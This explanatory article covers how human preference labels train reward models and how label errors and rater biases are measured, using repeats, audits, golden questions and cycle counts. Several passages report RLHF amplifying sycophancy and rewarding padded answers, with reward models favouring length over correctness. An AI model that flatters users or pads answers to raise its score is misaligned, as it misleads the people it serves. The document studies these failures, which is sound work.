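# Consistency checks and rubrics for human preference labels

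## How preference labels train a reward model, and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity or tone. The training data consists of preference labels, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt a person found better. The people who make these labels, for pay or as experts, are called raters. Some labels are wrong, careless or unstable, and developers have two broad ways to get better ones. They can check whether each rater is consistent, by repeating a question or looking for choices that contradict each other, or they can give raters a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for judging answers.

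Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then trains a reward model on preference labels to score any answer. Finally, the developer trains the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that score well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used these steps at OpenAI with 40 contractors and about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Raters preferred the output of a model trained this way to that of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

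Developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference labels matter most for tasks a program can't check. Outsiders see little of this data. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### From one label to a changed policy

A rater compares two answers to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" Answer A is "Six minutes from the boil, then straight into cold water." Answer B spends four paragraphs on egg size, altitude and freshness, and gives the same six minutes near the end. The rater picks A. The rater may also score how much better A is on a five- or eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training. The reward model then receives the prompt,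 the chosen answer and the rejected one.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. That number has to stand for everything the rater weighed. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, counts tone, format and length among the ingredients, next to helpfulness and honesty. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 under which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

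P(A over B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that prompt, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. P is 50% when the two scores are equal and 90% when A's score is 2.20 higher. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change P.

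Training fits the scores to the labels by making a loss as small as possible. For one label the loss is

L(θ) = −log σ(r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r))

where θ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights, y_c for the chosen answer, y_r for the rejected one, and log for the natural logarithm. If the chosen answer leads by 2.20, the loss is 0.11. If it trails by 2.20, the loss is 2.30. Suppose that a share q of the labels on pairs like this one favours A. The average loss is then lowest when σ(gap) = q, which means

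gap = log(q / (1 − q))

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that raters typically compare any one answer with another only once. A reward model is therefore trained on single choices across thousands of different pairs, not on a 90% share for the egg question, and it pools those choices by what the answers have in common. Sun and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions and with enough comparisons, such a network recovers the true scores up to an added constant.

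The policy comes last. Its training maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, where β sets how heavy the penalty is. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the policy that does this best:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The starting model gives answer y with probability π_ref(y | x), the ideal policy gives it with probability π\*(y | x), and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A against B by e^(gap/β). If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, a gap of 2.20 makes A nine times as likely as B. If β is 0.5, the same gap makes A 81 times as likely.

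### Three sources of conflicting labels

Not every rater will pick A. People in the field tend to call all such variation noise, which hides three quite different things.

Raters may make random errors, which are wrong labels that follow no pattern, such as clicking B when they meant A. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models a random error as an arbitrary label that replaces the true one, as might happen when a rater is tired or inattentive.

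Another rater has forty pairs to finish before lunch, reads neither answer to the end, and picks B because its four paragraphs look like more effort. The rater does the same on the next pair. This error is systematic because it consistently favors longer answers.

A third rater reads both answers carefully and prefers B because they once ruined an egg at altitude. This preference is not a labeling error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same case more generally, with one user liking a detailed answer that another finds too wordy. Sometimes raters interpret the question itself differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so all of them judge soundly but measure different things.

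These categories are less distinct than the examples suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues also stress that people often answer without holding any view. Such answers add random error if the rater chooses at random, and systematic error if the rater falls back on a habit. When two answers are nearly identical, there may be no correct label, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) acknowledged. The Bradley–Terry model is also compatible with raters who make no errors. In one derivation by Sun and colleagues, each rater has a fixed opinion of an answer, made up of its true value plus a personal leaning, and the only randomness is in which rater is chosen.

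### When a fifth of the labels flip at random

Suppose that 90% of careful raters prefer A. With no errors the fitted gap is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20. Now let a random 20% of labels come out reversed. A collects the unreversed labels of its supporters and the reversed labels of its opponents:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The gap falls from 2.20 to log(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05. The fall is steep because reversed labels add a lot to the loss when the scores are confident. At a gap of 2.20, each one adds about twenty times as much as a correct label.

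A still wins, though. In general, if p is the share of careful labels that favor a response and ε is the rate at which labels flip at random, the observed share is (1 − 2ε) times as far from one half as p is. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, random errors narrow the gap between the two responses but don't change which one wins.

Whether the shrinking matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, which is true for picking the best of several finished answers. But when the scores are used to train a policy, their size matters too. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies, because the formula for π\* uses the size of the scores. In the egg example with β = 1, the odds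 for A drop from 9 to 2.8. A lighter penalty (a smaller β) would correct this pair, but no single β corrects every pair, because flips shrink the gap proportionally more when the preference is clear. A 99% preference keeps 29% of its gap, while a 60% preference keeps 59%.

If the flip rate ε is known, the damage can be reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a corrected loss for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model. The correction subtracts the expected contribution of reversed labels and divides by 1 − 2ε. For example, with a flip rate of 0.20, an observed share of 0.74 is corrected to (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90. At ε = 0.5, the divisor is zero and the labels carry no information. The book puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%.

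The weak point is the assumption that every pair has the same error rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, and Sun and colleagues assume, reasonably, that raters err more often when two answers are close in quality. In one of their worked cases, the share of correct labels rises from 67% to 84% when the product of rater skill and the spread in answer quality roughly triples, so either better raters or answers that differ more in quality can make labels more accurate.

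### When unsure raters choose the longer answer

In this case, the same 20% of raters are unsure and choose the longer answer, while the other 80% judge carefully. The table compares this case with random flips, for pairs in which careful raters favour the shorter answer to different degrees. A positive gap means the shorter answer scores higher.

| Careful raters who prefer the shorter answer | Gap without errors | Gap with 20% random flips | Gap when 20% choose the longer answer |
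|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.41 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.05 | −2.44 |

In the 50% row, careful raters find the two answers equally good, and the answers differ only in length. Random flips leave the gap at zero, but the length habit puts the longer answer ahead by 0.41. In the 55% row, the length habit reverses the sign of the gap, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer.

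The reward model learns from all the pairs together, so this lead extends beyond prompts about eggs. Unsure raters follow the same habit on prompts about tax and poetry, and length is the feature that predicts this part of their labels. Longer answers therefore score higher even on prompts that no rater saw, and training the policy to raise its score can encourage padding.

A much weaker bias is enough. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under strain may come to favour emotionally validating answers. Their numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic applies to any rating habit. If the habit raises the share of labels favouring an answer from 50% to 53%, it adds 0.12 to the reward gap. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3 on every prompt where the habit operates. Collecting more labels averages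 out random error but doesn't remove the 0.12.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for answers that agree with a user's mistake. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers earn more reward on average exactly when the average log-odds, taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, favour agreement. Their proof assumes unlimited data, and real training only approximates the ideal policy. Log-odds depend on the margin of each win, and the same logic applies to length. If the longer answer gets 55% of the votes on nine pairs and 5% on a tenth, it wins nine of the ten pairs, but the average log-odds favour the shorter answer because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

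*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers in real preference labels were slightly longer than rejected ones, an effect the paper calls consistent but modest. This is weak evidence of error, since a longer answer may be better. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models for length bias while holding correctness fixed. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, had a language model pad them from about 170 words to about 480, and compared both versions with wrong solutions. An older reward model picked the correct solution no more often than chance at ordinary length, but at a high rate once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against wordiness, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer.

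### Measuring agreement

A developer who sees 74% of labels go to A cannot tell what produced that share. Perhaps 90% of careful raters favour A and a fifth of the labels were flipped by mistake. Careful raters may also split 74 to 26 with no errors, or a fifth of all raters may choose B because it is longer while 92.5% of the rest favour A. All three cases produce the same share and the same gap of 1.05. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that choices between two answers cannot identify which types of rater produced them. Identifying the types requires rankings of three or more answers.

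The usual next step is to measure inter-rater agreement, meaning how often different raters give the same label to the same pair. Raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters match, includes many matches that can occur by chance. Two raters who chose labels by tossing coins would match on about half of all pairs.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and each picks the longer answer 70 times. They agree on the longer answer for 58 pairs and on the shorter for 18, so p_o is 0.76. p_e is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore 0.18 / 0.42, or 0.43, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

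Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with missing labels, graded scales and any number of raters. For these 100 pairs, it is also 0.43.

Both figures depend on how the analyst codes the labels. If the analyst records the same choices as "left" and "right", with positions shuffled so that each side wins half the time, chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.52, because the raters' shared preference for length now counts as agreement beyond chance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk conclude that quality control based on agreement does not remove a bias that raters share. Low agreement does not prove that raters did poor work, either. When careful raters split 90 to 10 on a question, two of them picked at random agree only 82% of the time.

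### What each remedy can catch

Repeated questions measure repeat agreement, which is how often a rater gives the same label when shown the same pair again. They catch random errors, because a rater seldom makes the same slip twice. They also catch raters who have no opinion and guess each time. But they miss raters who always pick the longer answer or interpret "helpful" in an unusual way, because those raters are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues highlight this limitation of consistency checks.

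Cycle checks look for a rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three scores can reproduce those choices, so any Bradley–Terry reward model will fit at least one of them poorly. The rater may have made a mistake, or judged one pair on accuracy and the next on tone. Cycle checks also miss fixed habits. A rater who always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, because ranking by length puts all answers in a single order.

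Rubrics are meant to reduce the errors those checks miss. If a rubric penalizes padding, an unsure rater has a better guide than length, and raters who understood "helpful" differently now answer the same question. Where raters disagree about what to value, a rubric replaces their judgement with its writer's. A badly chosen criterion then becomes a systematic error that every rater shares, so no agreement statistic will reveal it.

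## What asking the same question twice can reveal: the statistics

Repeating a single pair reveals little about a rater, because someone who guesses at random will match their own earlier choice half the time. The way a rater makes mistakes determines how many repeats a developer needs and whether having an expert check the labels would work better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both checks, assuming the rater reads some pairs carefully and guesses on the others.

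### A rater who sometimes guesses

In the model, the rater reads a share η of the pairs carefully and picks either answer with probability 1/2 on the rest. On a pair read carefully, the rater picks answer A with probability p, the share of the population that would pick A. Careful raters may therefore disagree, as they did over the boiled egg, where 90% preferred A. The developer sees the labels but doesn't know η.

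A random guess contradicts the careful judgement half the time, so a rater who guesses on 20% of pairs reverses 10% of the labels. In general, the flip rate is ε = (1 − η)/2, where η is the share of pairs the rater judges carefully. A developer who can measure η can therefore calculate the flip rate that the corrected training loss requires.

Suppose an expert judges the same pair and picks A with probability p_e. If the rater guessed, the two match half the time. If the rater read the pair, they match when both pick A or both pick B, which has probability

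p · p_e + (1 − p)(1 − p_e) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

Weighting the two cases by 1 − η and η, and writing c for 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2), gives

P(rater matches expert) = (1 + cη)/2

If the expert also has a 90% chance of preferring A on the egg question, c is 0.64. Over many pairs, the average of c, written c̄, replaces c. It measures how much careful raters and the expert share clear preferences. It is 1 if everyone always picks the same answer, and 0 if every pair is a toss-up.

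For a repeated pair, the second opinion is the rater's own. A guess again matches half the time. A careful reading matches with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is the share of carefully read pairs on which the rater has no settled view and might as well toss a coin the second time. So

P(rater matches own earlier label) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

The method is attractive because its result doesn't depend on the population share p. A careful rater with unusual tastes will score well on agreement with their own earlier answers, even if they score poorly on agreement with an expert.

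### How many pairs it takes

Both formulas have the form (1 + cη)/2, with c equal to c̄ for an expert audit and to 1 − δ for repeats. Suppose a developer wants to tell a fully attentive rater (η = 1) from one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs (η = 0.8), and accepts a 5% chance of error each way. If the two raters' match rates are a and b, the number of pairs required is roughly

n = [1.645 · (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

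where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the last 5% of a bell curve.

| c | Match rate if η = 1 | Match rate if η = 0.8 | Pairs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 86% | 107 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 74% | 530 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 62% | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 54% | 27,000 |

(The approximation breaks down in the top row, where an attentive rater never misses. There the developer can fail anyone who misses once, and a slack rater survives 29 pairs just under 5% of the time.)

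If δ is 0.1, the second row applies to repeats. The developer shows 107 pairs twice and passes anyone with 98 or more matches. If c̄ is 0.3, the fourth row applies to an expert audit, which needs about 26 times as many pairs. The gap between the raters' match rates shrinks from nine percentage points to three, which multiplies the number of pairs by nine. The rest of the increase comes from the match rates being closer to 50%, where they vary more from sample to sample.

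Liu and colleagues imagine a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week. Adding 107 repeats would increase one week's work by about 11%, while auditing 2,800 pairs would require an expert to redo nearly three weeks of the rater's output. They point out that a company that could afford the audit could hire the experts to do the labelling, but would then need someone to check the experts' labels.

In practice, raters often see far fewer repeats. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how similar two AI answers were, gave each rater three repeats. If those had been preference labels with δ = 0.1, a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs would have given consistent answers on all three repeats 64% of the time, and a fully attentive rater would have been inconsistent at least once 14% of the time. A developer can therefore use three repeats per person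 to describe a group of raters, but not to decide whom to dismiss.

### What no audit can beat

Counting matches throws information away. A cleverer auditor would pay more attention to disagreements on clear pairs than on close ones. Liu and colleagues prove a limit for every such rule, including rules that use the true p of every pair. The chance of passing a slack rater plus the chance of failing an attentive one is at least

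½ · e^(−nD)

Here n is the number of audited labels and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two raters' label distributions differ on a single pair. When careful raters split 90 to 10, the attentive rater picks the favourite 90% of the time and the slack rater 82%, so D is about 0.029. Reducing the two error rates to a total of 10% then takes at least 55 labels. When careful raters split 60 to 40, the two raters pick the favourite at nearly the same rate, 60% and 58%, so D falls to 0.0008 and the minimum rises to about 1,940 labels.

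A second pair of results concerns how accurately η itself can be estimated. From an expert's matches, no method can guarantee an average error smaller than some constant times 1/(c̄√n). From repeats, the limit is a constant times 1/((1 − δ)√n). By this measure, repeats are better than the expert audit whenever 1 − δ is larger than c̄.

The paper applies the audit limit to four preference datasets. Reducing the total error to a reasonable level takes 100 to 500 audited labels per rater for PKU-SafeRLHF (harmlessness and helpfulness), HelpSteer (ratings on five attributes) and UltraFeedback (scores from GPT-4), and far fewer for Skywork's curated collection, where most pairs have a clear winner. Simulated repeats had a lower total error than the audit limit over a wide range of sample sizes, and the advantage was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close.

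Liu and colleagues simulated this comparison without having raters relabel anything. They chose values of δ and drew 10,000 artificial sets of matches for each setting. Because they didn't have a crowd's votes on each pair, they took p from reward models or from scores, and for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork they adjusted the reward model's probabilities to fit the labels on average. A model adjusted in this way may output 60% either because people really split 60 to 40 on each pair or because everyone agrees on each pair and the model can't predict which response they prefer. In the second case, an expert reading the pairs could easily tell which response people prefer, so the audit figures for the vaguer datasets may be too pessimistic.

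### Questions with a known answer

Audits look much better where a label is simply right or wrong, as in most older annotation work. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend that an expert inspect a random sample of each batch of labels, and they calculate how large the sample must be. If the developer only has to accept or reject the batch, they can use acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing in which the expert inspects a fixed number of labels and sends the whole batch back if more than a set number are wrong. This takes up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), only 18% of the publications with human annotation reported an error rate from an expert's inspection of a sample, and none gave a statistical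 reason for the sample's size.

A developer can create the same favourable conditions inside a preference task by planting golden questions, which are pairs whose better answer is already known. For these pairs, c is close to 1, as in the top row of the table, and a few dozen are enough. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive two requirements for golden questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The answer must be nearly certain, or the developer will penalise raters for honest disagreement. The question must also look like the others, or raters will recognise it and save their effort for it.

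They find candidates by taking the pairs on which an existing reward model's predicted probability is furthest from 50%. In the tenth of pairs where the model was most confident, it agreed with the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. They suggest that experts then remove unsuitable pairs. This review matters because a reward model biased toward long answers will be most confident about pairs in which the long answer won.

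To test the idea, the researchers recruited 90 raters on Prolific, a website for hiring study participants. Each rater judged which of two answers was safer for nine prompts, two of which were checks. For half the raters, the checks were golden questions. The other half got the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone who passed both checks earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

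| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven questions, passed both checks | Accuracy, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both checks separated the raters, and the golden questions did so somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points against 7. The difference between those gaps is about 0.3 of a question per rater, which, with 45 people in each group, is weak evidence that the golden questions work better. The added instructions also had a flaw, because Liu, Cai and colleagues assigned the "correct" response at random. On a question about making a former partner feel bad through social media, the instruction pointed to the response with the harmful advice, so a rater who followed the general rule of choosing the safer answer failed that check. Since every rater was offered the same bonus, the experiment can't show whether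 the bonus made anyone more careful.

Golden questions and repeats don't suit labels from a chatbot's ordinary users, who write their own prompts and won't answer the same question twice on request. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and estimating attention from how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. The estimate depends on knowing how much better the stronger model is, so the method first needs a few dozen expert labels. For example, a user who picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time may be paying full attention, if that answer is better in 60% of comparisons, or may be paying attention to only a fifth of comparisons and guessing on the rest, if it is always better.

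### Paying for consistency

Once a developer has a match rate, it can base the rater's pay on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two contracts that do this. Under a bonus contract, the rater gets a fixed extra sum if the number of matches reaches a threshold. Under a linear contract, every match adds to the pay. In their analysis, the rater dislikes effort and risk, and chooses η after seeing the contract. The benchmark is the outcome the developer could get if it could observe η.

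With n repeats, the developer's shortfall from that benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/√(I·n·log n) under the best bonus contract and to 1/(I·n) under the best linear one. No contract of any form improves on the second rate. Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one match or mismatch tells about η:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

Quadrupling the repeats cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under a linear contract, but only to a little under half with a bonus, because raters adjust their effort to the threshold. With more repeats, a rater making the same effort is less likely to miss the bonus, so the rater reduces effort until missing it is a real possibility again. The developer then has to compensate a cautious rater for that risk. In one simulation with 100 repeats and a threshold of 85%, the best available bonus led the rater to read 82% of the pairs carefully, for an expected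 match rate of 90%. If the developer could have observed η, it would have asked the rater to read 94% of the pairs carefully.

A contract's performance also depends on which check it uses. For a rater at η = 0.9, one repeat with c = 0.9 provides about 24 times as much information as one audited label with c = 0.3, so a linear contract based on the audit would need about 24 times as many labels to do equally well. These results hold for large n and give only the rate at which the shortfall shrinks, so a developer with forty repeats per rater can't conclude from them that linear pay is better.

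### Memory, close calls and fixed habits

The model doesn't account for raters recognising a repeated pair. Suppose raters remember their first answer on half of the repeats and give it again. The slack rater's match rate rises from 86% to 93%, and the attentive rater's from 95% to 97.5%. Separating them then takes about 226 repeats instead of 107. A developer who doesn't suspect this and keeps the threshold at 98 matches out of 107 will pass 78% of the slack raters.

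Spacing the repeats out should make raters less likely to recognise them. In *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024), people recognised repeated images less often as the gap grew from 8 images to 32, and beyond 32 most struggled with the task. Long texts may be easier or harder to remember than pictures. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* left at least 12 items between a pair and its repeat and swapped the two answers' sides. The swap is worth copying because it makes a rater who always clicks on the left contradict themselves on every repeat instead of appearing perfectly consistent.

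Longer gaps create a different problem because raters learn on the job. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) observes that perfect agreement with one's earlier labels would rule out any gain in competence. A rater who has become better at spotting factual errors by Thursday will contradict some of Monday's labels, and the formula will count that as guessing. The repeats may also do some harm. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff that retesting can encourage carelessness and lower standards in tired raters.

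The most doubtful assumption is that δ is small and known. Liu, Wang and colleagues mostly set it at 0.02 in their pay calculations and tried values up to 0.20. When ten raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged 75 comparisons of AI answers again after three days, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and less often where their first preference had been slight. If the raters read everything carefully, δ was roughly 0.64; the estimate is inexact because their scale allowed ties and the model doesn't. At that value, telling η = 1 from η = 0.8 would take nearly 1,900 repeats.

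This weakens the claim that repeats work regardless of how close the pairs are. The claim holds for the formula, which doesn't include p, but only because δ is fixed there. If δ grows as the answers get closer in quality, the advantage of repeats over audits will be least certain on datasets like PKU-SafeRLHF, where the simulations found it largest. Repeats could still do better than audits, since c̄ also falls on close pairs.

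Using the wrong δ also leads to misjudging raters. The estimate of η is (2 × match rate − 1)/(1 − δ), so a match rate of 86% means η = 0.8 if δ is 0.1, and η = 1 if δ is 0.28. The 68% above fits an attentive rater with δ = 0.64 just as well as a rater with δ = 0.1 who reads two pairs in five. More repeats won't distinguish these two cases. Golden questions might, because the match rate on them depends on η alone. A rater who gets 90% of them right has η = 0.8, and a repeat rate of 86% then implies δ = 0.1. This works only if the rater reads hard pairs as carefully as golden questions, which are easy by design.

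A smaller problem is that the formula for η assumes that a rater who reads a pair carefully the first time also does so the second time. If attention lapses independently on each showing, a rater with η = 0.8 reads only 64% of repeated pairs carefully both times. The match rate falls to 79%, and the formula returns η = 0.64. The check still detects the inattentive rater, and more easily, but the flip rate derived from it will be too high.

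A rater who always picks the longer answer never fails a repeat. With δ set at 0.1, the formula gives this rater η = 1.11, which Liu, Wang and colleagues round down to a perfect 1. Their model can't represent such a rater because it assumes that anyone who isn't reading carefully is tossing a coin. Paying raters for matches makes this omission worse, because a rater who wants the bonus without the work can earn all of it by following a fixed rule, which takes only a few seconds per pair.

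A perfect score is a little suspicious. If δ is 0.1, an honest and attentive rater gives matching answers on all 107 repeats only 0.4% of the time. A developer could therefore look more closely at any rater who does, although that rater may just have remembered their earlier answers.

An expert audit is better at detecting a rater who always picks the longer answer. If the expert picks the longer answer on half of the pairs, that rater matches the expert 50% of the time, while an attentive rater with c̄ = 0.3 matches 65% of the time, and telling the two raters apart takes about 115 audited pairs. If the expert picks the longer answer 60% of the time, it takes about 1,000. Golden questions take even less effort, provided that the developer has deliberately included pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly right.

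## What cycles in a rater's choices can reveal: the statistics

When a pair is repeated, a rater who remembers it can give the same answer without rereading it. A cycle check avoids this by using each pair only once. But it catches only mistakes that contradict the rater's other choices, and many mistakes don't.

### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count these contradictions. In one of their examples, a dog chose between six foods, two at a time. It preferred meat to pear, pear to apple, and apple to meat. Three choices like these form a circular triad, the smallest possible cycle.

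Nobody has to inspect every triad to count the circular ones. When a rater compares three answers in all three pairings, there are eight possible outcomes. In six of them one answer beats both others, and in the other two each answer wins once, which makes a cycle. An answer that beat s others is the winner of s(s − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of answers it beat. Subtracting these from the total number of triads leaves the circular ones:

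T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(sᵢ, 2)

Here n is the number of answers, sᵢ is the number of wins for answer i, C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three answers from n, and C(sᵢ, 2) is sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2. Harris and McShane (2024), in *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads*, give the largest possible T as (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence turns the count into a score between 0 and 1:

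ζ = 1 − T / T_max

Suppose a rater compares five answers to one prompt in all ten pairings, and the answers win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. There are ten triads. In 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 of them, one answer beats the other two, so the remaining two are circular. Five answers can form at most five circular triads, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

A score of 0.6 is close to what guessing would produce. A rater who tossed a coin for every pair would produce 2.5 cycles on average, because each of the ten triads is circular in two of its eight possible outcomes. The table shows how often three hypothetical raters would produce each number of cycles on five answers. The column for guessing comes from Harris and McShane's counts. The other two columns are for raters who have a definite order in mind but reverse each label at random with the stated probability.

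| Circular triads | 10% of labels reversed | 20% of labels reversed | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 31% | 12% |
| 1 | 16% | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 16% | 23% | 23% |
| 3 or more | 13% | 28% | 53% |

When a rater compares five answers in all ten possible pairs, two cycles are as likely from someone who guesses every time as from someone who gets four labels in five right. Having no cycles on one prompt is weak evidence of care, since a guesser has a 12% chance of producing none. With six answers and fifteen comparisons, that chance falls to 2.2%. A dog that compared six foods produced five cycles out of a possible eight, which is the average for coin flips.

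A developer should therefore add up cycles over many prompts before judging a rater. Over seven prompts with five answers each, the rater who reverses 10% of labels averages 6.3 cycles in total, and the guesser averages 17.5. A developer who sets a threshold between these figures will misjudge each of them about 5% of the time.

### From error rate to cycle rate

Suppose a rater's true order is A, B, C, and each label is reversed independently with probability ε. A cycle can arise in two ways. Either the rater gets A–B and B–C right and reverses A–C, which has probability ε(1 − ε)², or the rater reverses A–B and B–C and gets A–C right, which has probability ε²(1 − ε). Adding these gives

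P(cycle) = ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

At ε = 0.2, that is 16%. If the rater instead sees one pair twice, the two labels match when both are right or both are reversed:

P(match) = (1 − ε)² + ε²

At ε = 0.2, the rater gives the same label on 68% of repeats and contradicts the earlier label on 32%. The contradiction rate is twice the cycle rate for every ε, so a repeat is twice as likely as a triad to expose an error, and it takes two labels instead of three.

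Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a rater who reverses 5% of labels from one who reverses 10%, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. The approximation used earlier for repeats and audits gives the totals below.

| Check | What the rater judges | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats that raters never remember | 172 pairs, twice each | 344 |
| Repeats that raters remember half the time | 373 pairs, twice each | 746 |
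| Separate triads | 373 sets of three answers | 1,119 |
| All pairs among five answers | 66 sets | 660 |

Sets of five need fewer labels than separate triads because each label belongs to three triads. The saving is less than threefold because one bad label can create several cycles, and the extra cycles add little information. The second row shows how the ranking changes if raters recognise half of the repeated pairs and copy their first answer. Repeats then expose errors only as often as triads do, and sets of five need fewer labels than repeats do.

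A developer also can't tell from a cycle which label is wrong. Reversing any one of the three labels breaks the cycle, and if errors are equally likely on all three comparisons, there is no reason to suspect one label over another.

Some careless habits are easy to catch this way. If the developer shuffles the positions of the answers, a rater who always clicks on the left one is in effect flipping a coin, so about a quarter of that rater's triads will be circular.

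### Errors that leave no cycle

The formula ε(1 − ε) assumes that every pair is equally easy to get wrong. This can mislead, because the number of cycles a reversed label creates depends on which pair it affects. Suppose a rater ranks a set of answers consistently but reverses one label, choosing Y over X although X ranks higher. An answer that ranks above both still beats both, and one that ranks below both still loses to both, so neither forms a cycle with X and Y. An answer Z that ranks between them does, because the rater prefers X to Z, Z to Y, and Y to X. The reversed label therefore creates one cycle for each answer ranked between X and Y.

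The dog's choices show the effect at its largest. Four of its five cycles involve the choice of apple over meat. If the dog had chosen meat, meat would have beaten all five other foods, apple would have lost to all five, and the number of cycles would have fallen from five to one. That one changed label would have raised the coefficient from 0.375 to 0.875.

Reversing two neighbours in the ranking creates no cycle, because the choices still form a consistent order with those two answers swapped. Among n answers, n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs are neighbours, a share of 2/n. If every pair is equally likely to be the one reversed, checking for cycles misses a single error 40% of the time with five answers and 67% with three.

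In practice neighbours are the pairs that raters are most likely to get wrong, since they are closest in quality. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, analyse this case with a Bradley–Terry model in which the answers' scores are equally spaced. If the spacing is 1, a rater reverses neighbours 27% of the time and answers two places apart 12% of the time. Three answers then form a cycle with probability

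0.73² × 0.12 + 0.27² × 0.88 ≈ 0.127

A developer who sets this equal to ε(1 − ε) will conclude that the rater reverses 15% of labels, but the true average over the three pairs is 22%.

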